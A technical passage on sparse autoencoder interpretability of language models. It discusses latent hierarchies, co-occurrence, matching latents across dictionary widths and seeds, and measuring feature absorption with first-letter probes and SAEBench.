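An SAE based on matching pursuit produced no hierarchy for CLIP. It chooses latents one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left unexplained, which probably discourages similar latents from firing together. It still gave the most accurate reconstruction, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for the TopK SAE. The absence of co-occurring parents and children therefore came from the training method and does not show that CLIP's representations lack hierarchical structure.

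#### Similar children and duplicates

Latents with the same parent can be so similar that they may be duplicates. Grandien and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity between these siblings. For CLIP, it averaged 0.02 in the TopK SAE and 0.32 in a Matryoshka SAE trained with several limits on the number of active latents. In the Matryoshka SAE, about 1,700 latents, roughly half of those in its hierarchy, had a similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Most of them were at the lower levels.

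Two latents with a similarity of 0.5 can still differ considerably. If each fires on 1,000 images, they share 667, and each fires without the other on the remaining 333. Latents for tennis rackets and tennis serves could overlap this much because photographs of serves contain rackets. Grandien and colleagues conclude that it is hard to automatically separate very similar concepts from true duplicates. The Matryoshka SAE also had the deepest hierarchy, so the training that kept parents and children active together may have added redundancy.

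Their examples show that families can form for different reasons. One parent for birds has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appear among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another parent groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. This seems to come from CLIP's training on captions, where all three can be called "pool", so the family may describe CLIP correctly even though the pictures have little in common. A third family, centred on birds in flight, includes plants and pictures of the moon, and Grandien and colleagues attribute it to spurious co-occurrence.

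#### Ordering 269,580 latents

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests how often such an order corresponds to meaning. The researchers recorded which latents fired in 36 SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on 168,964 tokens made only of English letters, each placed after the same kind of short prompt. Every token counts once, so common words have no more influence than rare ones. They kept 269,580 latents that fired on at least 30 tokens but no more than half of all the tokens.

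One latent lies below another in this order if at least 70% of the tokens that activate it also activate the other. Many latents lie below several others, so the researchers paired each one with the smallest latent above it. They then tested whether the lower latent's concept was a kind of the upper latent's concept. A language model wrote a short rule for each latent from examples, and the researchers applied the rules to tokens not shown to the model. A pair passed if the upper latent's rule matched the lower latent's tokens and the lower latent's rule did not match the rest of the upper latent's tokens.

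| Upper latent fires on | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% of tokens | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% of tokens | 37 | 3% |

For example, latents for Reuters and CNN both lie below one for news media. As a control, the researchers replaced the upper latents with others of the same size, and none of the resulting pairs passed. Specific upper latents therefore give a useful hierarchy without labels, although with only 40 pairs the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

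For 87% of the lower latents, the smallest latent above them is broad, meaning that it fires on over 10% of tokens. If the rates in the table hold for the whole collection, only about 7–12% of all the pairs that satisfy the inclusion rule are true "kind of" relations. Researchers who report such a hierarchy should therefore also report how often the upper latents fire.

An experiment on artificial data in the same work shows how the shape of the data alone can produce a hierarchy. The researchers trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no cluster containing another. The latents' regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while their regions for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of the inner neighbours. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a straight line, so a latent that fires on an inner cluster will usually fire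 on the clusters beyond it too. This makes the inner cluster look like a parent.

### Pairs that fire together far more than chance

The same researchers also selected 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five or ten times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they had a language model write a rule describing the tokens on which both latents fired, then tested the rule on new tokens. The rule's F1 score was above 0.7 for 37 pairs, or 31%. Rules for the tokens on which only one of the two latents fired did no better than chance.

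A language model then compared the shared tokens with those of each latent. In 14 of the 37 pairs, the shared tokens had the meaning expected from combining the two latents. In one of these pairs, one latent fired on names of ancient peoples and places, the other fired on words for old or outdated things, and both fired on words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". In 16 pairs, the shared tokens captured only part of what the latents had in common. In the last seven, the language model found no common meaning in the latents themselves, although their overlap was clear. For instance, a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting and arranging both fired on verbs meaning "insert", "attach" or "delete".

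The researchers interpret this as two latents combining to express a concept that neither expresses alone. Imperfect duplicates might produce a similar pattern, in which both latents fire on a clear common core of tokens and each also fires on an arbitrary set of others. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses the shared concept, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

Strong co-occurrence did not guarantee a meaningful overlap. In six of the 120 pairs, the shared tokens had no describable pattern, and one of these pairs fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance. The language model's impressions could not replace a test on new tokens, because the model was about as likely to judge that the overlap captured what the two latents shared in pairs with a good rule (38%) as in the others (37%).

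### Different causes with the same counts

A group of co-occurring latents can have at least five causes, and each calls for different further evidence:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two latents for the same object in a picture | Nearly identical decoder directions, and no consistent difference between the inputs |
| Composition | A day of the week and "no space in front" | Each part keeps its meaning in new combinations |
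| Ambiguity | Two senses of "how" | The model's predictions are divided between the two readings |
| A multi-dimensional feature | Days of the week arranged in a ring | Activations vary smoothly around the ring |
| Corpus statistics | Birds in flight and the moon | The association disappears in other data |

A multi-dimensional feature needs more than one direction to represent it. Clarke and colleagues found that the days in the weekday group form a ring in calendar order, which agrees with earlier work by Engels and others. A dictionary can cover such a ring with several latents, each responding to one stretch of it, and neighbouring latents fire together where their stretches overlap.

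Suppose that 120 of 10,000 tokens are spread evenly around a ring, and four equally spaced latents each cover a third of it. Each latent fires on 40 tokens and shares 10 with each neighbour. By chance, two neighbours would share 40 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.16 tokens, so their lift is 10 / 0.16 = 62.5. Their Jaccard similarity is 10/70, or 0.14, and their phi is 0.25.

Now suppose two latents represent two senses of "how". Each fires on 40 tokens, and both fire on the same 10 ambiguous ones. This pair has the same four counts as two neighbours on the ring, so every measure based on those counts is also the same. Composition could produce these counts too, if each latent represented a separate property and 10 tokens had both.

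The strengths of the latents don't distinguish composition from ambiguity either. In the group for "of", one latent grows weaker as another grows stronger, which Clarke and colleagues describe as composition. They found much the same trade-off in the group for "how", but describe it as ambiguity. The difference between the two interpretations comes mainly from what the words mean to a reader. The "of" group could also reflect a single scale from "some" to "all" that the dictionary happens to cover with two latents.

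Duplicates are easier to recognise when two latents overlap almost completely, but many pairs overlap only partly, as the Matryoshka SAE shows. The latents in such a pair may be imperfect copies, or they may track different features that usually appear together in the data. Chen and colleagues note that features co-occur strongly when one concept is highly correlated with another or when the data mix several concepts. Both can happen without the model treating the features as a unit.

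Word counts can also produce groups of latents that look sensible, without any information about how the model uses the latents. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) sorted 2,048 GPT-2 latents into groups by which tokens tend to appear together near their strongest firings, then checked whether the latents in a group favoured the same type of token, such as punctuation or letters. With their method, 76% of latents matched the main type in their group, compared with 85% when groups were based on a plain count of the tokens near each latent's firings. This comparison favours the plain count, because the researchers used the same tokens to assign the types.

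Testing on data from a different source can reveal some of these accidental groups. If two latents fire together in news photographs but separately in other pictures, their association comes from how news photographs are composed or what they tend to show.

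## Matching latents between dictionaries of different sizes

Training a second dictionary is another way to find out which latents are accidental. If a latent reflects something in the model's activations, a similar one should appear when researchers train another SAE on the same activations with more latents or just a different random seed. But latents come in no particular order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 500 in another, and researchers first have to decide which latents count as the same.

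### How researchers match latents

The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two decoder directions, which compares what the latents write:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

Computing the cosine similarity between latents' decoder directions requires only the dictionaries' weights. The alternative is to run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate the latents' activation strengths. Leask and colleagues prefer decoder cosine because it takes less compute and reflects a latent's effect on the reconstruction. For two narrow GPT-2 dictionaries, they found that the two measures agree closely when the cosine is above 0.5. Between two different models, however, only the correlation is meaningful, because directions in one model's activation space don't correspond to directions in another's.

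Most studies count two latents as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions almost never come close to this, and in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. But a latent that mixes features can pass the threshold. One that writes equal parts of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a "capital S" latent could match both a "starts with S" latent and a "capitalised" latent. The "short" latent that has absorbed "starts with S" writes *s* + *t*, so it would also match a clean "starts with S" latent.

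Cosine and correlation can disagree in either direction. Suppose a narrow dictionary's S latent fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, and specific latents in a wider dictionary absorb 700 of them, so the wide S latent fires only on the other 300. It still writes *s*, so the cosine is 1, but if both S latents always fire at the same strength, the correlation is only 0.53. Conversely, "short" latents in two dictionaries could fire on the same 100 tokens while one writes *t* − *s* and the other writes *t* + *s*, which are at right angles.

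Researchers must also decide how many partners a latent may have. The simplest method pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and maximizes either the total similarity or the number of pairs above the threshold.

One-to-one matching can miss splits. If the narrow S latent splits into two exclusive latents that fire on 600 and 400 of its tokens, their correlations with it are 0.76 and 0.61, so the method pairs it with the larger piece and leaves the smaller one unmatched. The method then counts the narrow latent as having survived and the smaller piece as new, although the only change is a split. In this example, a wide latent that fires only on the narrow latent's tokens needs to cover just 52% of them to pass.

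The two methods gave almost the same results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). But both papers compared dictionaries of equal width. The choice of method may matter more when the widths differ, because one latent should then more often correspond to several.

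### Adding and swapping latents

Besides the base64 split, Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for mathematical text split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics. In 2024, Templeton and others trained much wider dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A smaller dictionary had a broad San Francisco latent, while a wider one had latents for particular places in the city, such as Alcatraz, near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. But the wider dictionary also had latents for individual chemical elements that the smaller one did not represent.

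Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate these two effects of width. They add latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measure the change in reconstruction error. The stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in N} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j \in W} f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here N is the set of latents from the narrow dictionary, W is the set from the wide one, and b is the average of the two dictionaries' offsets, weighted by the number of latents from each.

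Leask and colleagues call a wide latent novel if adding it to the narrow dictionary lowers the error, because it supplies information the narrow dictionary lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if adding it raises the error, because the stitched dictionary then encodes the same information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by decoder cosine. In GPT-2, a wide latent counts as novel if its cosine with every narrow latent is below 0.7, roughly the value above which adding a latent raised the error instead of lowering it. For Gemma, they set the cutoff at 0.4.

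They applied this to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the 768-latent dictionary. One of these fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On the tokens where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rises on these tokens, but only from 2.23 to 2.52. The phrase is harder than average for both dictionaries, but the smaller one's error rises more because it has no latent for the phrase.

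A reconstruction latent has to replace its narrow counterparts rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link every pair of narrow and wide latents whose cosine similarity is above the cutoff, then swap each connected group as a whole. Unlike one-to-one matching, this can keep all the pieces of a split together. They turned the 768-latent dictionary into the 12,288-latent one in four stages by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Both steps lowered the error on average, but adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping groups lowered it.

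In many groups, some wide latents had high cosines with several narrow ones, so these groups were not simple splits. A latent for a compound such as "blue square" would produce this pattern. The cosine rule may also miss some compounds. A latent that combines equal parts of three perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even if the narrow dictionary already had all three.

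### Taking latents apart

To look for compounds more directly, Leask and colleagues used their meta-SAE, the second-level SAE that divided "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, and learns to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

The parts of the "Einstein" latent also include astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby divides into parts that include sports, words that begin with R, and Ireland. One for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

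The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary, then retraining the encoder, made the decompositions only slightly less accurate. Many latents in a wide dictionary thus look like combinations of latents from a narrow one. Levinson later based a training penalty on this idea.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it is also a sparse dictionary, so its parts needn't be fundamental either. The "Einstein" result could mean that the latent absorbed the "scientist" direction, or that the model's own direction for Einstein overlaps with its direction for scientists. The meta-SAE uses only directions, so it can't distinguish these explanations, but firing counts could help. Absorption is more likely if a "scientist" latent in the same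 dictionary fires on the names of other physicists but not on "Einstein".

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary width gives a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units cannot be divided further. Narrow dictionaries lack some features, and wide ones contain compound latents. They recommend trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models and did not test dictionaries as wide as Anthropic's.

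### How much changes with the random seed

Two dictionaries of different widths also start training from different random values, set by a number called the seed. A latent may therefore lack a match because of the seed rather than the width. To measure the effect of the seed alone, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with different seeds but the same width, data and data order. They counted a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching gave it the same partner by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

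Only 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. These two cases differ in more than width, but Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as they increased the width for Pythia alone. Overlap also fell when they allowed more active latents, and it rose with longer training. When they compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

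Latents that recurred in more runs generally had better descriptions, but some that appeared only once were also easy to describe, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Unmatched latents are not necessarily noise, even when overlap is low. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each with 16,384 latents, and compared decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and around 10% in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of latents in the unstable group.

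These unstable latents seldom recurred individually, but the space they spanned was much the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but directions matching those in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it differently each time. If the same thing happens in language models, the co-occurrence counts for latents in such a region would depend on the seed, because the latents themselves do.

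*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language models, but this is the average similarity of all matched pairs, not the share above a threshold. If 70% of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of latents had no good match.

### Massive activations

One known source of disagreement between seeds is an unusual direction found in many language models. On some tokens, a few entries of the activation vector are extremely large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these massive activations cause a single direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers it studied. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent, or with several that partly point along it and whose other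 components cancel. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it does not favour one solution over another.

Different seeds therefore produce different latents for the same direction, and these latents can seem very important. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by how much switching each one off worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

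Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. That share fell slightly in GPT-2, from 47% to 44%, and rose in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 48% to 61%. Only about 1% of latents helped reconstruct the dominant direction, and doubling the width of a GPT-2 dictionary did not increase their number.

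Massive activations are thus unlikely to explain most of the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. But Delisle and Tan did not repeat that experiment. They trained narrower dictionaries on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer updates), while Paulo and Belrose's 30% comes from a feedforward network, a component within a layer. The correction matters most when matching only the latents that seem most important, because almost all of them can be among the least reproducible.

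### Latents that persist as width grows

Peng and colleagues tested a prediction from their recovery theorem, that wider dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They call a latent persistent if it has a one-to-one match in every wider dictionary, at a threshold of 0.7.

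By decoder cosine, 72.6% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary were persistent, as were 69.4% in the Nemotron one. Each had a match at all five larger widths. By activation correlation, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Peng and colleagues also trained some Gemini dictionaries again from another seed, which gives a useful baseline:

| Width | Gemini latents matched with another seed | Gemini latents that persist | Nemotron latents that persist |
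|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

These figures all use decoder cosine. At 512 latents, nearly all the Gemini latents reappear with another seed but only 59% persist when the width changes, so most of the losses come from the change in width. At 32,768, the number of latents without a match is about the same in another dictionary of the same width as in the wider dictionaries, so much of the apparent change with width could be due to the seed.

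Some latents in narrow dictionaries that disappear in wider ones are mixtures of several concepts. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the widest dictionary has a separate latent for each.

Persistent latents also tend to fire more often. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent fires more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80–92% of the time. The recovery theorem predicts this, but the result is only weak evidence for the theorem, because any dictionary has more training examples from which to learn a frequent pattern. Paulo and Belrose found a similar link between frequency and overlap across seeds.

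Peng and colleagues found about as many frequent latents in wide dictionaries as in narrow ones, along with many more rare ones. This is evidence against the idea that wider dictionaries divide every broad latent. When they sorted the same texts into non-overlapping clusters for comparison, the broad clusters disappeared as the number of clusters grew. That is partly unavoidable, because each text belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a TopK SAE can describe the same text with both a broad latent and a specific one.

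### Parent latents that vanish and return

Peng and colleagues predicted that lost parent latents return in wider dictionaries. They tested this on first letters, places and species, whose hierarchies are known. For each category, they chose the single latent and firing threshold that best identified it on half the data, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of the three hierarchies, the average score was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

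Words that begin with *a* show a parent latent vanishing and returning. The table gives the share of words on which the Gemini dictionaries' "starts with *a*" latent fires, alongside the latent for the two-letter beginning:

| Words beginning with | "a" latent at width 512 | "a" latent at 2,048 | Two-letter latent at 2,048 | "a" latent at 131,072 | Two-letter latent at 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
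| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% | 95% | 75% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% | 93% | 80% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% | 98% | 77% |

At 2,048 latents, the general latent has large gaps, and a specific latent covers most of the words in each gap. The specific latents also write part of the "a" direction, so this is absorption in the usual sense. Co-occurrence would reveal the change between dictionary sizes. At 2,048 latents, the "a" and "ab" latents can fire together on at most 24% of the *ab* words. At 131,072, they must fire together on at least 70%, because the shares in the table add up to 170%.

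The directions also change. The median cosine between the latent that best detects words beginning with *a* and those that best detect two-letter beginnings such as *ab* falls from 0.14 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the one with 131,072. This fits Peng and colleagues' explanation that the specific latents no longer include the shared parent direction once the parent has its own latent.

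However, Peng and colleagues also raised the limit on active latents as width increased. They allowed 32 active latents per text in dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents, 64 in those with up to 32,768, and 128 in the two widest. When they trained narrower dictionaries with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. Absorption saves an active latent, which matters less when 128 are allowed. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that too low a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

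The return of parent latents is thus poor evidence that extra width alone restores them. Width still seems to matter when the limit is tight, because the "a" latent lost most of its *ab* words between 512 and 2,048 latents while the limit stayed at 32. For the control, Peng and colleagues retrained dictionaries at 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents but not at 2,048, where the table shows the split. The widest Gemini dictionary also trained for twice as long as the others, which may have helped it recover its parent latents.

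### Finding parents and children without labels

Peng and colleagues also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for parent-child pairs using only firing counts. They treated a latent as active on a text if its strength was above 0.05, and linked a parent to a child if the pair met these conditions:

- The child fires on at least 100 texts, the two fire together on at least 100, and the parent fires more often than the child.
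- The parent fires on at least 70% of the child's texts, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.
- The child fires on no more than half of the parent's texts.
- The parent is at least five times as likely to fire on the child's texts as on texts in general.

The last condition excludes any parent latent that fires on more than 20% of texts, leaving 154,316 pairs. Removing links that skipped a generation, such as one from food to cheddar when cheese was between them, left 114,762. Other chains run from food to potatoes to hash browns, and from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

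These pairs show that a wide dictionary can contain many broad latents alongside specific ones that fire with them. Like Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies, the pairs omit the most severe cases of absorption, but a parent can still qualify if it does not fire on up to about 30% of the texts where its child fires.

Not all the links mean "is a kind of", either. The food hierarchy includes a latent for the standard sentence about percent daily values on nutrition labels, which appears in texts about food but isn't a food. Peng and colleagues chose the published hierarchies because they were easy to interpret, and did not measure how many of the 114,762 pairs link a latent to a true subtype. The confidence intervals also assume that the texts are independent, but the collection may contain duplicates.

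### Why the results seem to conflict

The 30% overlap and 70% persistence are compatible because they describe different groups of latents. The 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary has 2,974 persistent latents, which could match at most 2.3% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072. The wide dictionary could contain all of them and still share only 30% of its latents with a dictionary trained from another seed. Leask and colleagues likewise asked how much of a wide dictionary is missing from a narrow one, while Peng and colleagues asked how much of a narrow dictionary remains in the wide ones.

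The two groups disagree about whether compounds are inevitable in wide dictionaries. L0 stayed between 35 and 44 in all of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, although the widest had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest. If Peng and colleagues are right, the wide dictionaries may have produced compounds because they could not activate enough latents, rather than because they were wide. Repeating the stitching and meta-SAE experiments at several values of L0 would test this.

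However, raising L0 to keep parent latents intact may make other latents less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 80 reduced the share of highly stable latents from 62% to 50%. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active latents from 32 to 128 in the narrower dictionary, persistence at 4,096 latents fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

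A sparsity penalty that is too weak can also cause splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes dictionaries of increasing width for a small network trained on three simple logic tasks. As the dictionary widened, the number of features found levelled off with an adequate L1 penalty but kept growing at every width tested with a very weak one. The right amount of sparsity for a real language model is unknown.

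The type of model may matter too. Peng and colleagues used embeddings that summarise whole texts, whereas a residual stream has a vector for every token and carries information for predicting the next one. They list residual streams as a next step, so their 70% figure may not apply to the GPT-2 and Gemma dictionaries in most co-occurrence studies. At 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues matched 54.5% of latents across seeds, while Paulo and Belrose matched 42%. But Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, so the difference may not be due to the type of model.

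Differences in threshold also make studies harder to compare. If Leask and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.7 for Gemma instead of 0.4, they would have counted more latents as novel. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowered the stable share for every type of SAE they compared, but did not change which types were most stable. Rankings within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons of percentages from different studies.

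Latents could also persist merely because all the dictionaries learned from the same texts. Peng and colleagues checked this by training dictionaries with 16,384 latents on different collections, including one pair where only one collection contained Wikipedia material. Between 26% and 59% of directions still had a match. The share of principal components with a match was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so the shared directions are not just the main ways in which the texts vary.

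### From stability to faithfulness

A latent that persists across dictionaries may reflect a mistake that training repeats. All these dictionaries minimise similar losses, and a loss that rewards absorption may reward it at every width. The matching criteria can also miss absorption. The S latent that lost 700 of its 1,000 tokens still has a cosine of 1 with the intact one, and two latents can have a correlation of 0.7 even when one is missing almost half of the other's tokens.

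Song and colleagues describe consistency as a prerequisite for canonical units, not proof of them. Even a lack of consistency is hard to interpret, because if a model represents something in a plane, such as the days of the week arranged in a ring, dictionaries trained with different seeds may divide the plane differently even though each covers it well.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability therefore depends on structure the model learned in training, which the descriptions alone would not reveal. They also removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction. Removing stable latents damaged next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents are less active.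 This suggests that the stable latents together carry information the model needs, but it does not show that any one of them corresponds to a single variable in the model.

Matches between models are indirect evidence too. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 one-to-one matches between the widest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, or 8% of their latents, at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. One matched pair fires on texts about trade tariffs. Each model's activations evidently have something in common across these texts, but both models processed the same texts, and either could produce this shared pattern without using a separate variable for tariffs.

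## Checks against labelled concepts

Comparing dictionaries can't show whether a latent has gaps unless researchers know every input on which it should fire. For a spelling feature such as "starts with S", they can list every matching token and check whether the latent fires on each one. They can also compare the absorption suggested by firing counts with a separate measure of it.

### The first-letter task

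Chanin and colleagues used tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. They placed each token in a prompt after a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and had Gemma supply the letter. They recorded the activation vector at the token itself, before the model answers. Gemma identifies first letters well for tokens of any length, though it gets worse at spelling out whole words as they get longer.

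Each letter has its own linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector whether the token starts with that letter. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space that estimates how the model represents the letter. The probes were trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest.

They then searched for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma's layers. They used the dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest.

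No dictionary's latents matched the probes' performance. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on tokens with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one, and at high L0 the reverse was true. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter.

The researchers also tested whether these latents affect the model's answers. They switched off the latent for a token's true first letter and set another letter's latent to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries in layers 7–9, this often made the model give the new letter, but the averages combined tokens where the edit worked completely with tokens where it had no effect. Absorption could explain the failures. For example, switching off the S latent changes nothing on a word where another latent supplies the S direction.

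### The gap at "short"

In a layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" detector, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the S probe's direction.

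To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

Here g[y] is the model's raw score for the correct letter, and the sum covers the other 25 letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that only the missing latent could change the answer. Switching off latent 1085 changed m by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

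Ablating latent 1085 could have impaired spelling for another reason, since it might have removed the information that the word was "short". The researchers therefore removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what remained. This second ablation had no significant effect, so latent 1085 had contributed to spelling "short" through the S direction.

Firing counts could not have shown this, since they would record only that latents 6510 and 1085 don't fire together.

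### From one word to an absorption rate

Before measuring absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues had to account for ordinary splits. If one latent covers capital L and another covers lowercase l, neither has an arbitrary gap. They identified such splits with k-sparse probing, which tests how well a small number (k) of latents can together detect a concept. They trained a classifier with an L1 penalty on all the latents, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a new classifier on only those.

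The researchers treated each added latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, a second latent raised the score for L by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Extra latents made almost no difference for N. The researchers judged that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would work well. Splits were more common at low L0.

They then calculated the absorption rate in four steps:

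1. They found test tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired, including any latents from a split.
2. On up to 200 of these tokens per letter, they estimated the effect of switching off each active latent.
3. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect led the next by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
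4. They divided the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, varied greatly between letters, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in dictionaries they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK dictionaries for Llama. They concluded that adjusting width or L0 alone would not solve the problem.

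The absorption rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing direction. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

### How SAEBench changed the measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the measure for a set of eight standard tests, which they ran on more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. They dropped the ablations so that the test would work at every layer. Instead, they calculate how much of the probe's direction each latent writes:

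$$c_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Here a_i is the latent's strength, d_i is its decoder direction and p is the probe's direction. Let M be the total written by the letter's main latents and O the total written by other latents that contribute a positive amount. If M is less than the amount of p in the model's own activation, the token's score is

$$\frac{O}{M + O}$$

All other tokens that the probe classifies correctly score zero, and the dictionary's absorption fraction is the average over both groups. In the proof that absorption lowers the loss, the parent latent contributes 1 − δ of the parent's direction on a token with both features, and the child latent contributes the remaining δ. If the probe's direction matches the parent's direction, the token's score is δ. The original absorption rate would not count the token until δ reached 1.

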